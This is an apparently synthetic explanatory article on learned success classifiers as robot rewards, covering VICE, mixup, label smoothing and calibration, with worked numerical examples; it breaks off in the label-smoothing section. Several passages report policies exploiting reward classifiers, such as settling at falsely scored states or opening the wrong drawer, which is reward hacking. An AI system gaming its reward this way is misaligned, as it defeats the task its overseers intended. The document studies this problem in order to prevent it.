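# Mixup, label smoothing and conditional normalised maximum likelihood for robot success classifiers

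## How does a success classifier reward a robot, and why does overconfidence matter?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. At each moment the machine is in some state, which for a robot might be the positions of its joints and the objects around it, or just the current image from its camera. A learned rule, called a policy, chooses an action based on the state. The action leads to a new state, and a reward function gives that state a number. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an attempt, called an episode.

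The theory takes the reward function as given, but on a real robot somebody has to write it, and this is hard with camera images. A rule like "give a reward of 1 when the mug is on the coaster" needs a program that can find the mug and the coaster in a grid of pixels, which is much of the problem that learning from images was supposed to solve. Engineers often avoid this by adding hardware. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists thermal cameras for tracking fluids, motion capture for objects and accelerometers for doors, and every new task needs its own setup. Rules that are easy to write can also go wrong. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives the textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for picking up dirt and could get more reward by dumping the dirt and picking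 it up again.

Most people can tell at a glance whether a task is finished, even when they could not program a test for it. A success classifier uses this ability. A person supplies success examples, which are states or images showing the finished task, and a neural network learns to output the probability that the task is finished in a given state. That probability, or some function of it, is the robot's reward. The examples only have to show the result, so nobody needs to demonstrate how to reach it. Roboticists still use this approach. For example, *PAKT* (2026), a method that combines reinforcement learning with teaching a robot by hand, uses a classifier for each task, trained on about 1,500 success images and 3,000 failures and then frozen.

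### Where the failures come from

Examples of success are easier to collect than examples of failure. A mug can be off its coaster in endless ways, and no training set will include them all. A classifier trained on only some of these failures can be badly wrong about the rest. Because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, the policy can learn to reach states that the classifier wrongly scores as success. This is called classifier exploitation.

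Fu and colleagues proposed variational inverse control with events, or VICE, which takes its failures from the policy itself. The loop runs as follows.

1. A person collects success examples. Fu and colleagues used between 500 and 10,000, depending on the task.
2. The robot runs its current policy and records the states it reaches.
3. All of those states go into the training set as negatives, whatever they show.
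4. The classifier trains again on the success examples and the enlarged set of negatives, usually with equal numbers of each in a batch.
5. The policy trains on the reward from the new classifier, and the loop returns to step 2.

If the policy finds a state that the classifier wrongly scores as success, the classifier trains on that state with the label 0 in the next round. The original version needed millions of interactions and success examples that included actions as well as states. Singh and colleagues removed the first requirement by reusing old experience and the second by filling in the missing actions from the current policy, so that a person could specify a task with images alone.

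In simulation, Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier they trained only once, using states from a random policy as failures, and with a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. In one task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. With the fixed classifier it made little progress, ending 2.71 from the goal on average, compared with 0.64 with VICE and 1.61 with the true reward. A robot arm pushing a cylinder ended 0.25 from its target with the fixed classifier, 0.09 with VICE and 0.17 with the true reward. In a small maze, the true reward did best, at 0.11 compared with 0.20 for VICE.

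These figures are averages of five trials, and the results varied widely for the four-legged robot. Still, on the two harder tasks, a learned reward worked better than the correct one. The correct reward stays at 0 until the robot reaches the goal by chance, whereas the classifier's reward rose as the robot got closer. Rewarding partial progress is called reward shaping, and it is much of the reason for using success classifiers.

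### The ideal classifier on a short track

In a small example, an object slides along a track with positions 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the task is to move it to 1. The policy is still poor and has visited position 0 ninety-eight times, position 0.25 eight times, and the other three never. A person has supplied eight success examples, all at position 1.

Write p₊(s) for the share of the success examples that lie at state s, and p₋(s) for the share of the policy's visits that do. When positives and negatives carry equal weight, training the classifier means choosing, for each state, the output y that maximises

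p₊(s) log y + p₋(s) log(1 − y).

The derivative is zero when p₊(s)/y = p₋(s)/(1 − y), which gives the ideal balanced classifier:

D(s) = p₊(s) / (p₊(s) + p₋(s)).

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved this in *Generative Adversarial Nets* for a pair of networks, one that produces images and one that learns to tell them from real ones. VICE has the same structure, with the policy in place of the image producer.

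Under the formula, successes still score well above failures, even though step 3 labels the policy's genuine successes as failures. Suppose the policy improves until the object spends a fifth of its time at position 1. The ideal output there is 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 0.83. Even if the object is always at position 1, the output only falls to 0.5, while any failure the policy visits gets 0.

For the track as it stands now, the formula gives 0 at positions 0 and 0.25, 0/0 at 0.5 and 0.75, and 1 at position 1. The proof by Goodfellow and colleagues does not cover states where neither distribution has any mass, and it doesn't need to for their purposes. This is awkward for a robot, because it has to cross those states next and its reward there depends on how the classifier happens to extrapolate.

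### Why training drives the output to 0 and 1

Logistic regression, the simplest classifier, computes a logit z = ws + b from the position s and outputs p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The logit equals log(p/(1 − p)). Ordinary maximum-likelihood training minimises cross-entropy, which is the sum of −log p over the positives and −log(1 − p) over the negatives.

The data on the track are separable, meaning that some choice of w and b puts all the positives on one side of the boundary and all the negatives on the other. Doubling both values keeps the boundary in place but moves every logit further from zero in the correct direction, which makes every term in the loss smaller. This can be repeated indefinitely, so no finite weights minimise the loss, and training can always reduce it a little by making the classifier more certain.

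Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, in this situation, the weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps, while the boundary settles where it leaves the widest margin between the two classes. On the track, the boundary settles at 0.625, halfway between 0.25 and 1. The logits at the five positions are then in the ratio −5 : −3 : −1 : 1 : 3. When the odds of success at position 1 reach about a million to one, the classifier outputs 0.01 at position 0.5 and 0.99 at position 0.75, although there are no labels at either position. Further training pushes these outputs towards 0 and 1.

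The visit counts have also dropped out of the answer. Only the examples nearest the boundary fix its place, so eight thousand visits to 0.25 would lead to the same limit as eight. (Conditional normalised maximum likelihood, a later section's subject, keeps the counts in.)

There are some caveats. Logarithmic growth is slow, so a real classifier stops short of the limit, and the theorem mainly concerns linear models.

 

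Deep networks are unlikely to behave better. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data. A network also need not put its boundary at 0.625, because a sharp step at 0.3 or 0.95 fits all 114 labels on the track equally well.

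### Four ways to turn a probability into a reward

Researchers feed the classifier's output to the policy in several forms. With natural logarithms, they compare as follows.

| Reward | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| log p | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| logit, log p − log(1 − p) | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 |
| −log(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 |

*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), the paper that brought conditional normalised maximum likelihood to this problem, uses the plain probability as the reward. Singh and colleagues use log p, as does *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software suite for training real robots. VICE originally used the logit, which follows from its derivation. Its classifier has the form p_θ/(p_θ + π), where p_θ is a model of successful states and actions and π is the policy's probability of the action. The logit is then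 log p_θ − log π, a reward for likely success plus a bonus for keeping actions varied. The last form, −log(1 − p), comes from adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier learns to separate an expert's behaviour from the policy's.

The reward forms differ most when p is close to 0 or 1. Going from p = 0.0001 to p = 0.01 adds 4.6 to log p and to the logit, but only about 0.01 to p and −log(1 − p). Going from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds 4.6 to the logit and to −log(1 − p), and almost nothing to p or log p. So log p preserves differences among states that look like failures, −log(1 − p) magnifies differences among states that look like successes, and the logit does both. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern using the ratio p₊/p₋, whose logarithm is the logit of an ideal classifier.

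The sign of the reward also matters when episodes vary in length. Suppose an episode ends on success, and the reward is −log(1 − p). Finishing at p = 0.99 gives a reward of 4.61, but hovering at a state with p = 0.5 gives 0.69 a step, so seven steps of hovering give more reward than finishing. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that a reward that can never be negative cannot represent a task that the robot should finish quickly, and that log p, which is never positive, cannot represent a bonus for staying alive. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) saw the effect in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. On tasks where longer episodes went with better behaviour, −log(1 − p) often did best and log p worst. The advantage disappeared once they corrected for episode length, which suggests that much of it had come from the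 sign.

### Missing guidance and false success

Here is the track again, with the classifier at the stage of training described above.

| Position | Data | p | log p | Logit | −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 visits | 0.0000000001 | −23.0 | −23.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 8 visits | 0.000001 | −13.8 | −13.8 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.01 | −4.6 | −4.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | none | 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
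| 1 | 8 success examples | 0.999999 | 0.00 | 13.8 | 13.8 |

With p as the reward, moving the object from 0 to 0.25 raises the reward by one millionth. The policy gets no useful signal in the region it visits, and the classifier rates 0.5, the necessary next step, as a near-certain failure. Li and colleagues illustrate this problem with a maze where the robot starts in one corner and the success examples lie in the opposite one. A maximum-likelihood classifier trained to convergence gave almost no signal between the two corners. Standard remedies such as weight decay and early stopping smoothed the reward but created misleading peaks away from the goal.

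Position 0.75 has the opposite problem, false success. The classifier gives it 0.99 although the object has not arrived. Moving on to position 1 adds only 0.01 of reward per step, so a policy can exploit the error by settling at 0.75. Once the policy visits 0.75, VICE adds that position to the training set as a negative, which moves the boundary to 0.875. A frozen classifier never makes this correction. Missing guidance is harder for VICE to repair, because a policy that never reaches 0.5 never produces new data there.

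The table makes log p and the logit look more reliable as rewards than they are. Both still climb steeply from 0 to 0.5, but only because this classifier's logit is linear in position, which an image classifier's may not be. Singh and colleagues used log-probabilities and still found that a network's hard decision boundary made learning resemble learning from a sparse reward (one that is flat almost everywhere), so they added mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of examples. On their real robot, a classifier trained once in the ordinary way led to 0% success on all three tasks: pushing a mug, draping a cloth and shelving a book.

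False success remains a problem with much larger reward models. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores robot behaviour from images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but episodes in which the robot failed the task and opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. On a physical arm, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

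The usual accuracy check would not have caught this. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer, where chance would give 50%. Most failures in the test made little progress and were easy to reject, so the overall figure hid the weakness on wrong-drawer failures. Robometer stayed frozen throughout, so the experiment shows what happens when a policy trains against a fixed reward, but not how well retraining Robometer would have worked. *Robometer* (2026) documents a similar fault in a rival model, RoboReward, which often gave its top score when the robot handled the wrong object.

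### What "calibrated" means, and why it is hard to check

A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a study of robot policies that act on images and instructions, writes this as P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every c from 0 to 1, where C is the reported confidence and Y is 1 if the task succeeds. For example, the robot should succeed in 80% of the trials where the reported confidence is 80%. Large networks are often miscalibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the average confidence of an image classifier that was modern at the time was well above its accuracy, while the average confidence of an older, simpler network was close to its accuracy.

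A classifier with correct labels for every position would output 0 at both 0.5 and 0.75, because an object at either position has not reached the end of the track. It would be perfectly calibrated in this strict sense but useless as a guide for the robot. Li and colleagues argue that the reward should instead reflect whether a state might lie on the way to success. On this view, the classifier should output an intermediate value at an unvisited position, reflecting the lack of evidence, and the value should fall as failures accumulate. In this literature, "calibrated" often means something closer to this.

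Either version is hard to test. The overconfident classifier in the table passes a calibration check on all the available data, giving nearly 0 to the 106 failures and nearly 1 to the eight successes. Its errors lie at positions without labels. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards on held-out data does not solve this, because those data come from the same familiar states. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) found that such corrections fall short when the inputs shift away from the training distribution, and *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) still treats shift as a prominent problem. In reinforcement learning, the shift continues throughout training because every improvement in the policy brings new states.

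Estimating calibration error without new labels requires assumptions. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) introduces an estimator that, unlike earlier ones, doesn't need labels from the new setting. It works if the proportions of the classes change but the examples within each class keep looking the same. A robot breaks that condition because its failures change as it learns. Early on the object sits at 0, and later it stops at 0.75.

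## What does mixing success and failure examples do to the reward?

The classifier on the track was wrong at positions 0.5 and 0.75 because it had no labels there. Mixup fills the gap by blending pairs of training examples and their labels in the same proportion, then training the classifier on the results. A blend of 30% success and 70% failure gets the label 0.3. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues proposed the method in *mixup* (2017) for image and speech recognition networks, and Singh and colleagues applied it to robot rewards two years later.

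### How mixup makes its examples

Take two training examples, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), where x is a state or image and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Draw a random weight λ between 0 and 1. The blended example is

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

For images, the first line averages the two pictures pixel by pixel. The classifier then minimises the cross-entropy against the blended label:

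−ỹ log p(x̃) − (1 − ỹ) log(1 − p(x̃)).

The cross-entropy loss on a mixed example is smallest when the classifier's output p(x̃) equals the mixed label ỹ, so a more confident output no longer always lowers the loss. With a label of 0.5, an output of 0.99 gives a loss of 2.31, while an output of 0.5 gives 0.69.

The program shuffles a copy of a batch of examples and blends it with the original, which takes a few lines of code. If half the batch are successes, about half the pairs join a success to a failure. The rest join two examples with the same label, and the blend keeps that label. Zhang and colleagues found that blending only same-label pairs did not produce the gains they saw from mixup.

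The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1)(1 − λ)^(α−1). The experimenter chooses α, which sets how strongly the examples mix. At α = 1 both exponents are zero, so every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Smaller values push λ towards 0 or 1, so most blends look almost like one of the originals. At α = 0.2, about two thirds of the weights lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with a fifth at α = 1. Larger values push λ towards 0.5. As α approaches 0, mixup becomes ordinary training, and as α grows without bound, every blend becomes half and half (El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025, *Mixup Regularization*).

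Zhang and colleagues improved accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, with α between 0.1 and 0.4, while large values made the network underfit. Singh and colleagues used α = 1, which mixes examples more strongly. Stronger mixing makes sense for a reward, because the values between failure and success also matter.

### A straight line on the track

To see what mixup does to the track, first simplify it by putting all 106 visited states at position 0. The eight success examples stay at position 1. A blend that gives weight λ to a success and 1 − λ to a failure lands at

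λ · 1 + (1 − λ) · 0 = λ,

and its label is also λ. Position 0.5 therefore only ever appears with the label 0.5, and position 0.75 only with the label 0.75. Since cross-entropy is smallest when the output equals the label, the ideal classifier is the straight line

p(x) = x.

The answer doesn't depend on α or the number of examples, because they change how often training samples each point but not the label there. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derives the general formula: the ideal output at a point is the average label of all the blends that land there.

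| Position | p without mixup | p with mixup | log p | Logit | −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000000001 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.000001 | 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.75 | −0.29 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.999999 | 1 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |

The last three columns use the mixup probabilities. The infinite entries come from outputs of exactly 0 and 1, which a real network never quite reaches.

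With p as the reward, moving from 0 to 0.25 now adds 0.25 instead of one millionth. The false success at 0.75 also becomes less attractive, because going on to position 1 now adds 0.25 per step instead of 0.01. With log p, the reward rises by 0.69 from 0.25 to 0.5, by 0.41 from 0.5 to 0.75, and by 0.29 from 0.75 to 1. It rises most steeply far from the goal, which suits a policy that has barely started. With −log(1 − p), the increases are smallest far from the goal and grow closer to it.

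With the eight visits at 0.25 restored, α = 1 and equal numbers of successes and failures in each batch, the ideal output becomes 0.48 at position 0.5 and 0.74 at position 0.75, so little changes there. At position 0.25, all eight visits are labelled 0, but some blends of positions 0 and 1 also land there, with the label 0.25. The exact optimum is the line with a dip to 0 at that single point. A network with a smooth output can't reproduce the dip and would give about 0.2. This is a classification error, but a useful one, because the robot has made some progress by getting there.

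With mixup, the output again depends on visit counts. Eight thousand visits to 0.25 would pull the output there almost to 0 and the output at 0.5 down to 0.33.

### Where the straight line misleads

Mixup only labels points on straight lines between pairs of examples. If the object could overshoot to position 1.2, the classifier would have to extrapolate, as it did without mixup, and might well score the overshoot as a success. The same problem arises if the arm knocks the mug off the table, since no blend of earlier images shows a mug on the floor. So mixup mainly helps with missing guidance, and less with unfamiliar failures.

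The reward can be misleading even between examples, because the straight line joining them may pass through an obstacle. Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a wall down the middle and a doorway at one end. The blended examples lie on the direct line from start to goal, so a robot pressed against the wall 45% of the way across gets a reward of about 0.45. To reach the doorway, it has to leave that line for places where mixup has supplied no labels and the reward may fall. VICE partly fixes this, because a robot stuck at the wall keeps adding negative examples there, which lowers the score.

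Singh and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a hand-written reward. They wanted a robot to drape a cloth over a box, and they rewarded it for reducing the straight-line distance between its gripper and a target position. The gripper went directly to the target without draping the cloth. Policies rewarded by retrained image classifiers did drape it, so an image classifier doesn't necessarily reproduce the straight-line reward.

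With images, averaging a photograph of a mug at the table's edge with one of a mug on its coaster produces a double exposure with two faint mugs, unlike any photograph of a half-finished task. Mixup gives the double exposure the label 0.5, so the output for a real mug halfway across depends on how the network generalises. Zhang and colleagues showed that mixup made an image classifier's output change more gradually between training images, but they measured this on blended images.

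One response is to blend the network's internal features instead of pixels, as *Manifold Mixup* (2018) does. Its experiments include a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, which is closely related to the VICE classifier. Ordinary mixup was a useful regulariser there, and blending features improved the results further. Internal features may track physical positions better than pixels do, but this isn't guaranteed.

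Another response is to make failure examples from real footage. *RoboReward* (2026), a general-purpose reward model for robots, cuts videos of successful attempts short and uses the clips as failures, so its partial successes are physically possible. It also pairs videos with instructions they do not fulfil. Leaving out both kinds of artificial failure raised the model's mean absolute scoring error from 0.845 to 1.450.

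Blends of two successes can mislead as well, because they always carry the label 1. If a shelf has two free slots, a book placed halfway between them may jam against its neighbours, but mixup would label that position a success. Chidambaram and colleagues tested this situation with three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 2, where the outer points belong to one class and the middle point to the other. With α = 1, a small network gave the middle point a probability of 0.156 of belonging to the outer class, so it still classified the point correctly. That probability rose to 0.603 with α = 32 and 0.650 with α = 128, so the network misclassified the point in both cases.

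Such collisions seem to be rare in image datasets. On three standard datasets, the same researchers found that networks trained with mixup fitted the original images with an accuracy within 1% of that from ordinary training, even at α = 1024. The risk is probably greater when the classifier's input is only a few joint angles and object positions.

### What mixup does to calibration

The straight line on the track is badly calibrated in the strict sense. Most research on mixup and calibration uses test data that resemble the training data, and the results are mixed.

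*On Mixup Training* (2019) reported that mixup improved the calibration of image classifiers, but that blending the inputs without the labels did not give the same benefit. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, then proved a version of the claim for a linear classifier that separates two bell-shaped clouds of points. For this classifier, mixup lowers the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) when the model has about as many parameters as training examples, and raises it when the model has very few parameters for its data. They attribute the improvement to mixup limiting the weights of a large model, which could otherwise memorise its labels and push its outputs to the extremes. If the result carries over to neural networks, one trained with 80 success images looks like a case where mixup would improve calibration.

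Other work is less encouraging. *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes, 2020) presents evidence that mixup does not necessarily improve calibration. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) cites a finding that a mixup network's calibration can get worse after temperature scaling, a standard correction applied after training. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which mixup makes an otherwise correct model inaccurate. A quarter of the examples at x = −1 are positive, as are three quarters of those at x = 1. Ordinary logistic regression matches both frequencies exactly. Mixup trains the model towards a straight line between the two points, which the S-shaped logistic curve can't follow, so the best fit has a gentler slope and misses both frequencies.

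Some of the proposed improvements to mixup would be a poor fit for rewards. *Tailoring Mixup* blends similar examples more strongly and avoids blending dissimilar ones. On the track, this would weaken the blends between start and goal, which produce the slope. El-Laham and colleagues blend the network's predictions for two real inputs instead of the inputs themselves. On tabular and time-series data, this gave calibration as good as or better than earlier forms of mixup. But the version that blends final predictions never trains the network on an input between the two, so there would still be no training example at position 0.5.

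### VICE-RAQ: mixup with questions to a person

Singh and colleagues used mixup to smooth the classifier's hard decision boundary. It was one part of their method, VICE-RAQ, where RAQ stands for reinforcement learning with active queries.

The second part is off-policy VICE, Singh and colleagues' version of VICE that reuses old experience. The policy trains on a buffer of what its earlier versions did, and the classifier draws its negative examples from the same buffer. Strictly, old experience needs reweighting to match what the current policy would do, but they skipped this step, as earlier researchers had done without trouble.

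The third part is the queries. At fixed intervals, the robot shows a person the image that the classifier scores highest among those collected since the last query, and asks whether the task is finished. If the person says yes, the image joins the success examples; otherwise it stays a negative.

Asking about the highest-scoring states can catch the errors that a policy exploits, because those errors are false successes, which have high scores by definition. The usual advice in active learning is to ask about the examples the model is least sure of, but Singh and colleagues tried that and got poor results. Most uncertain states are failures, and the robot already has plenty of failure examples. A confirmed success is more valuable, particularly when the person started with only a few.

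The experiments compared VICE-RAQ with four alternatives. RAQ used queries without VICE's automatic negatives, and off-policy VICE used the negatives without queries. A third alternative trained the classifier once and never updated it. The fourth, tested only in simulation, gave the robot a true but sparse reward.

The simulated robot was a seven-joint arm that saw the scene only through colour images of 48 by 48 pixels. It had three tasks: push a mug to within 3 cm of its goal, open a cabinet door by 45 degrees, and pick up a tennis ball and hold it 20 cm above the table. Each task came with ten success images, and each method ran with five random seeds.

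VICE and VICE-RAQ solved the pushing task with every seed, while the other methods succeeded in only some runs. On the door task, VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100% success across seeds. VICE and RAQ each succeeded in only some runs, and the fixed classifier and the sparse reward failed with every seed but one. VICE-RAQ also did much better than the other methods at picking up the ball, and VICE did slightly better than RAQ.

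On a real arm, the person supplied 80 success images for each task and then answered 25 to 75 queries. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Queries | Robot time | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Classifier trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
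| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The queries cover well under 1% of the robot's steps, but combining them with VICE raised the success rate on pushing from 0% to 100%. On the bookshelf task, queries alone never succeeded, presumably because 75 answers leave most failures unlabelled, so the automatic negatives were essential. With ten trials per entry, the gap between 60% and 100% could be partly luck, but the gaps between 0% and 100% are hard to explain by luck.

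The bookshelf policy also put the book in different slots depending on where the arm started, usually choosing the nearest. A robot that tried to match a single goal photograph would always choose the same slot. This variation suggests that blending two successful placements did no serious harm on this task, despite the argument about jammed books.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of mixup, because the methods also differ in their queries and negatives. Singh and colleagues did test mixup while choosing their settings, and they report the result in one sentence of an appendix. In simulation, mixup with α = 1 "greatly helped" door opening and picking but slightly reduced performance on pushing. They give no figures or explanation. Pushing may have needed the least help, since even the sparse reward worked fairly often on that task. Smoothing may therefore have had less room to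 help, and it may have blurred the difference between a mug near the goal and a mug on it.

### Learning without resets: R3L and MEDAL++

In the VICE-RAQ experiments, a person had to reset the scene between attempts. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) tried to remove that work as well in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, R3L, trained a three-fingered robot hand to turn a valve and to slide beads along a rod. A third task, moving a loose object to a given position and angle, was run only in simulation.

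For each task, a person collected 200 images of the goal, which took less than an hour. The reward was the logit of a VICE classifier trained with mixup, without the original VICE's bonus for varied actions. The mixing weight was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to α = 1. When the classifier's probability follows the straight line p(x) = x, the logit is steep at both ends and flattest in the middle.

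A smooth reward was not enough, because without resets a policy that reaches the goal tends to stay there and so never practises reaching it from elsewhere. R3L therefore alternates between the main policy and a second one that seeks unfamiliar states, which scatters the objects. It also compresses the camera images with a separately trained network. In simulation, with ten seeds per method, only the full system solved all three tasks. On the real hand, Zhu and colleagues left out the image compression but kept the second policy. After 5 to 17 hours of training, depending on the task, the hand succeeded from nearly all starting positions, while VICE on its own failed from most of them.

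An early experiment in the same paper compared the learned reward with the true one. On the loose-object task in simulation, with resets and direct access to the object's position, learning took about 700,000 samples with VICE and 200,000 with the true reward. From camera images, learning took 800,000 samples with the true reward, and VICE did not reach the required accuracy. This seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues' finding that VICE beat a true reward on two tasks out of three. The results probably differ because their true reward was sparse, whereas the one here rose smoothly as the object got closer, so a classifier had no advantage in reward shaping.

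Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Improving Robots*, handled resets differently, with a method called MEDAL++. One policy does the task and another undoes it, so the robot can practise for hours with little help. A person first gives 50 demonstrations in each direction. The last 20 frames of each forward demonstration are the success examples, 1,000 images in total.

Sharma and colleagues explain clearly why the classifier needs restraint. Telling a goal image from the images that a clumsy policy produces is much easier than learning to reach the goal. The classifier soon gets nearly everything right, and its reward becomes sparse just when the policy needs guidance. They hold it back in several ways at once:

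- mixup
- spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply each layer's output can change with its input
- random crops and shifts of the images
- updating the classifier only once every 1,000 steps
- showing the classifier only the view from the wrist camera.

The reward, −log(1 − p), gives the robot the least incentive at the start of the task. This may matter less for MEDAL++ than for the other methods, because its demonstrations already show the robot how to begin.

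The real-robot experiments compared MEDAL++ with behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrations. Success rates come from 50 trials of the best version of each policy.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | MEDAL++ |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cube, familiar starting positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasp a cube, unfamiliar starting positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hang a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Cover a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
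| Insert a peg | 4% | 52% |

MEDAL++ had 10 to 30 hours of practice that behaviour cloning did not, so its gains over behaviour cloning measure the value of practice under a learned reward. In simulation, Sharma and colleagues also trained with the true reward and found that the learned reward could perform as well. This is good evidence for the regularised classifier as a whole, but it does not show which of the five measures were responsible.

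### How much of the credit belongs to mixup?

Among these robot papers, only the one by Singh and colleagues reports the effect of mixup alone, and only in that single sentence. Zhu and colleagues removed the second policy and the image compression in turn, but not mixup. Sharma and colleagues removed parts of the policy training and left the classifier's regularisation unchanged. *REBOOT* (2023), a later system for robot hands, describes mixup and a penalty on steep gradients as essential for keeping VICE stable on images, based on experience using the two together.

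The best controlled evidence comes from a related problem, adversarial imitation learning, where Orsini and colleagues tested seven ways of regularising the classifier, including mixup. Spectral normalisation did best overall, but older techniques such as dropout and weight decay often performed about as well. Explicit regularisation made a difference only on the harder tasks, starting with a simulated humanoid. The best regulariser also depended strongly on the classifier's learning rate, so comparing results with and without mixup while keeping everything else fixed can give misleading results.

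Those tasks used joint positions and similar measurements as inputs, and the demonstrations included whole trajectories. Training a VICE classifier from 80 photographs is harder and probably requires more regularisation. Even so, the study suggests that much of mixup's benefit may come from regularisation in general, which other techniques could also provide. Under the straight-line argument, mixup has a distinct role because blending examples creates intermediate labels between success and failure, which weight decay does not do. A fair test would compare mixup with spectral normalisation on the same image-based tasks, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method.

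Some robot research from 2025 and 2026 also uses mixup to train the policy itself. *ImMimic* (2025) blends human videos with robot data so that a robot can learn from both. Changing the mixing weight steadily during training worked better than drawing it from a Beta distribution. *TGM-VLA* (2026) blends three-dimensional scans of different scenes so that a policy learns to follow its instructions among irrelevant objects. Both use mixup to help the policy cope with more varied scenes, and neither uses it to change the shape of a reward.

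A smooth slope would also add little to some current success classifiers. *PAKT* turns its classifier's output into a reward of 1 if the output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. On the track with p(x) = x, that reward would stay at 0 until the object passed position 0.85, so the policy would get no benefit from the slope that mixup had built. PAKT can work with such a reward because its teaching by hand gives the policy help that the reward does not.

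## What does label smoothing add, and what is the evidence for it?

Label smoothing softens the labels of the real examples and creates no new ones. Mixup softens only the labels of its blends, leaving real successes at 1 and real failures at 0. With label smoothing, every success might get the label 0.9 and every failure 0.1, so the classifier no longer lowers its loss by pushing its outputs all the way to 0 and 1. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) traces label smoothing to the 1980s.

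### The ideal output

Let ε be the strength of the smoothing, a number between 0 and 1. Smoothing moves each label y part of the way towards one half:

ỹ = (1 − ε)y + ε/2.

A success gets 1 − ε/2 and a failure gets ε/2, so ε = 0.2 gives the targets 0.9 and 0.1.

Suppose that a state s appears many times in the training data and that a share q(s) of its labels are successes. Without smoothing, the ideal classifier outputs q(s). (With VICE's balanced batches, q(s) is the ratio p₊/(p₊ + p₋) derived earlier.) With smoothing, the average label at s is

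q(s)(1 − ε/2) + (1 − q(s))ε/2 = ε/2 + (1 − ε)q(s).

Cross-entropy is smallest when the output equals the average label, so this is also the ideal output:

p*(s) = ε/2 + (1 − ε)q(s).

Flipping a random fraction ε/2 of the original labels would lead to the same ideal output as label smoothing. Targets of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore amount to assuming that one label in ten is wrong.

Smoothing keeps the states in the same order, since p* rises whenever q does, but it pulls outputs towards 0.5. When a VICE policy has fully learned its task, the ideal output at the goal is 0.5 with or without smoothing. The ideal output for a visited failure rises from 0 to 0.1, so the gap between success and failure shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4.

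The formula applies only when s appears in the training data, because q(s) is undefined where there are no labels.

### The track with targets of 0.9 and 0.1

On the track, the formula fixes the outputs at three of the five positions.

| Position | Data | p | log p | Logit | −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 visits | 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 8 visits | 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.20 | 0.11 |
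| 0.5 | none | undetermined | – | – | – |
| 0.75 | none | undetermined | – | – | – |
| 1 | 8 success examples | 0.90 | −0.11 | 2.20 | 2.30 |

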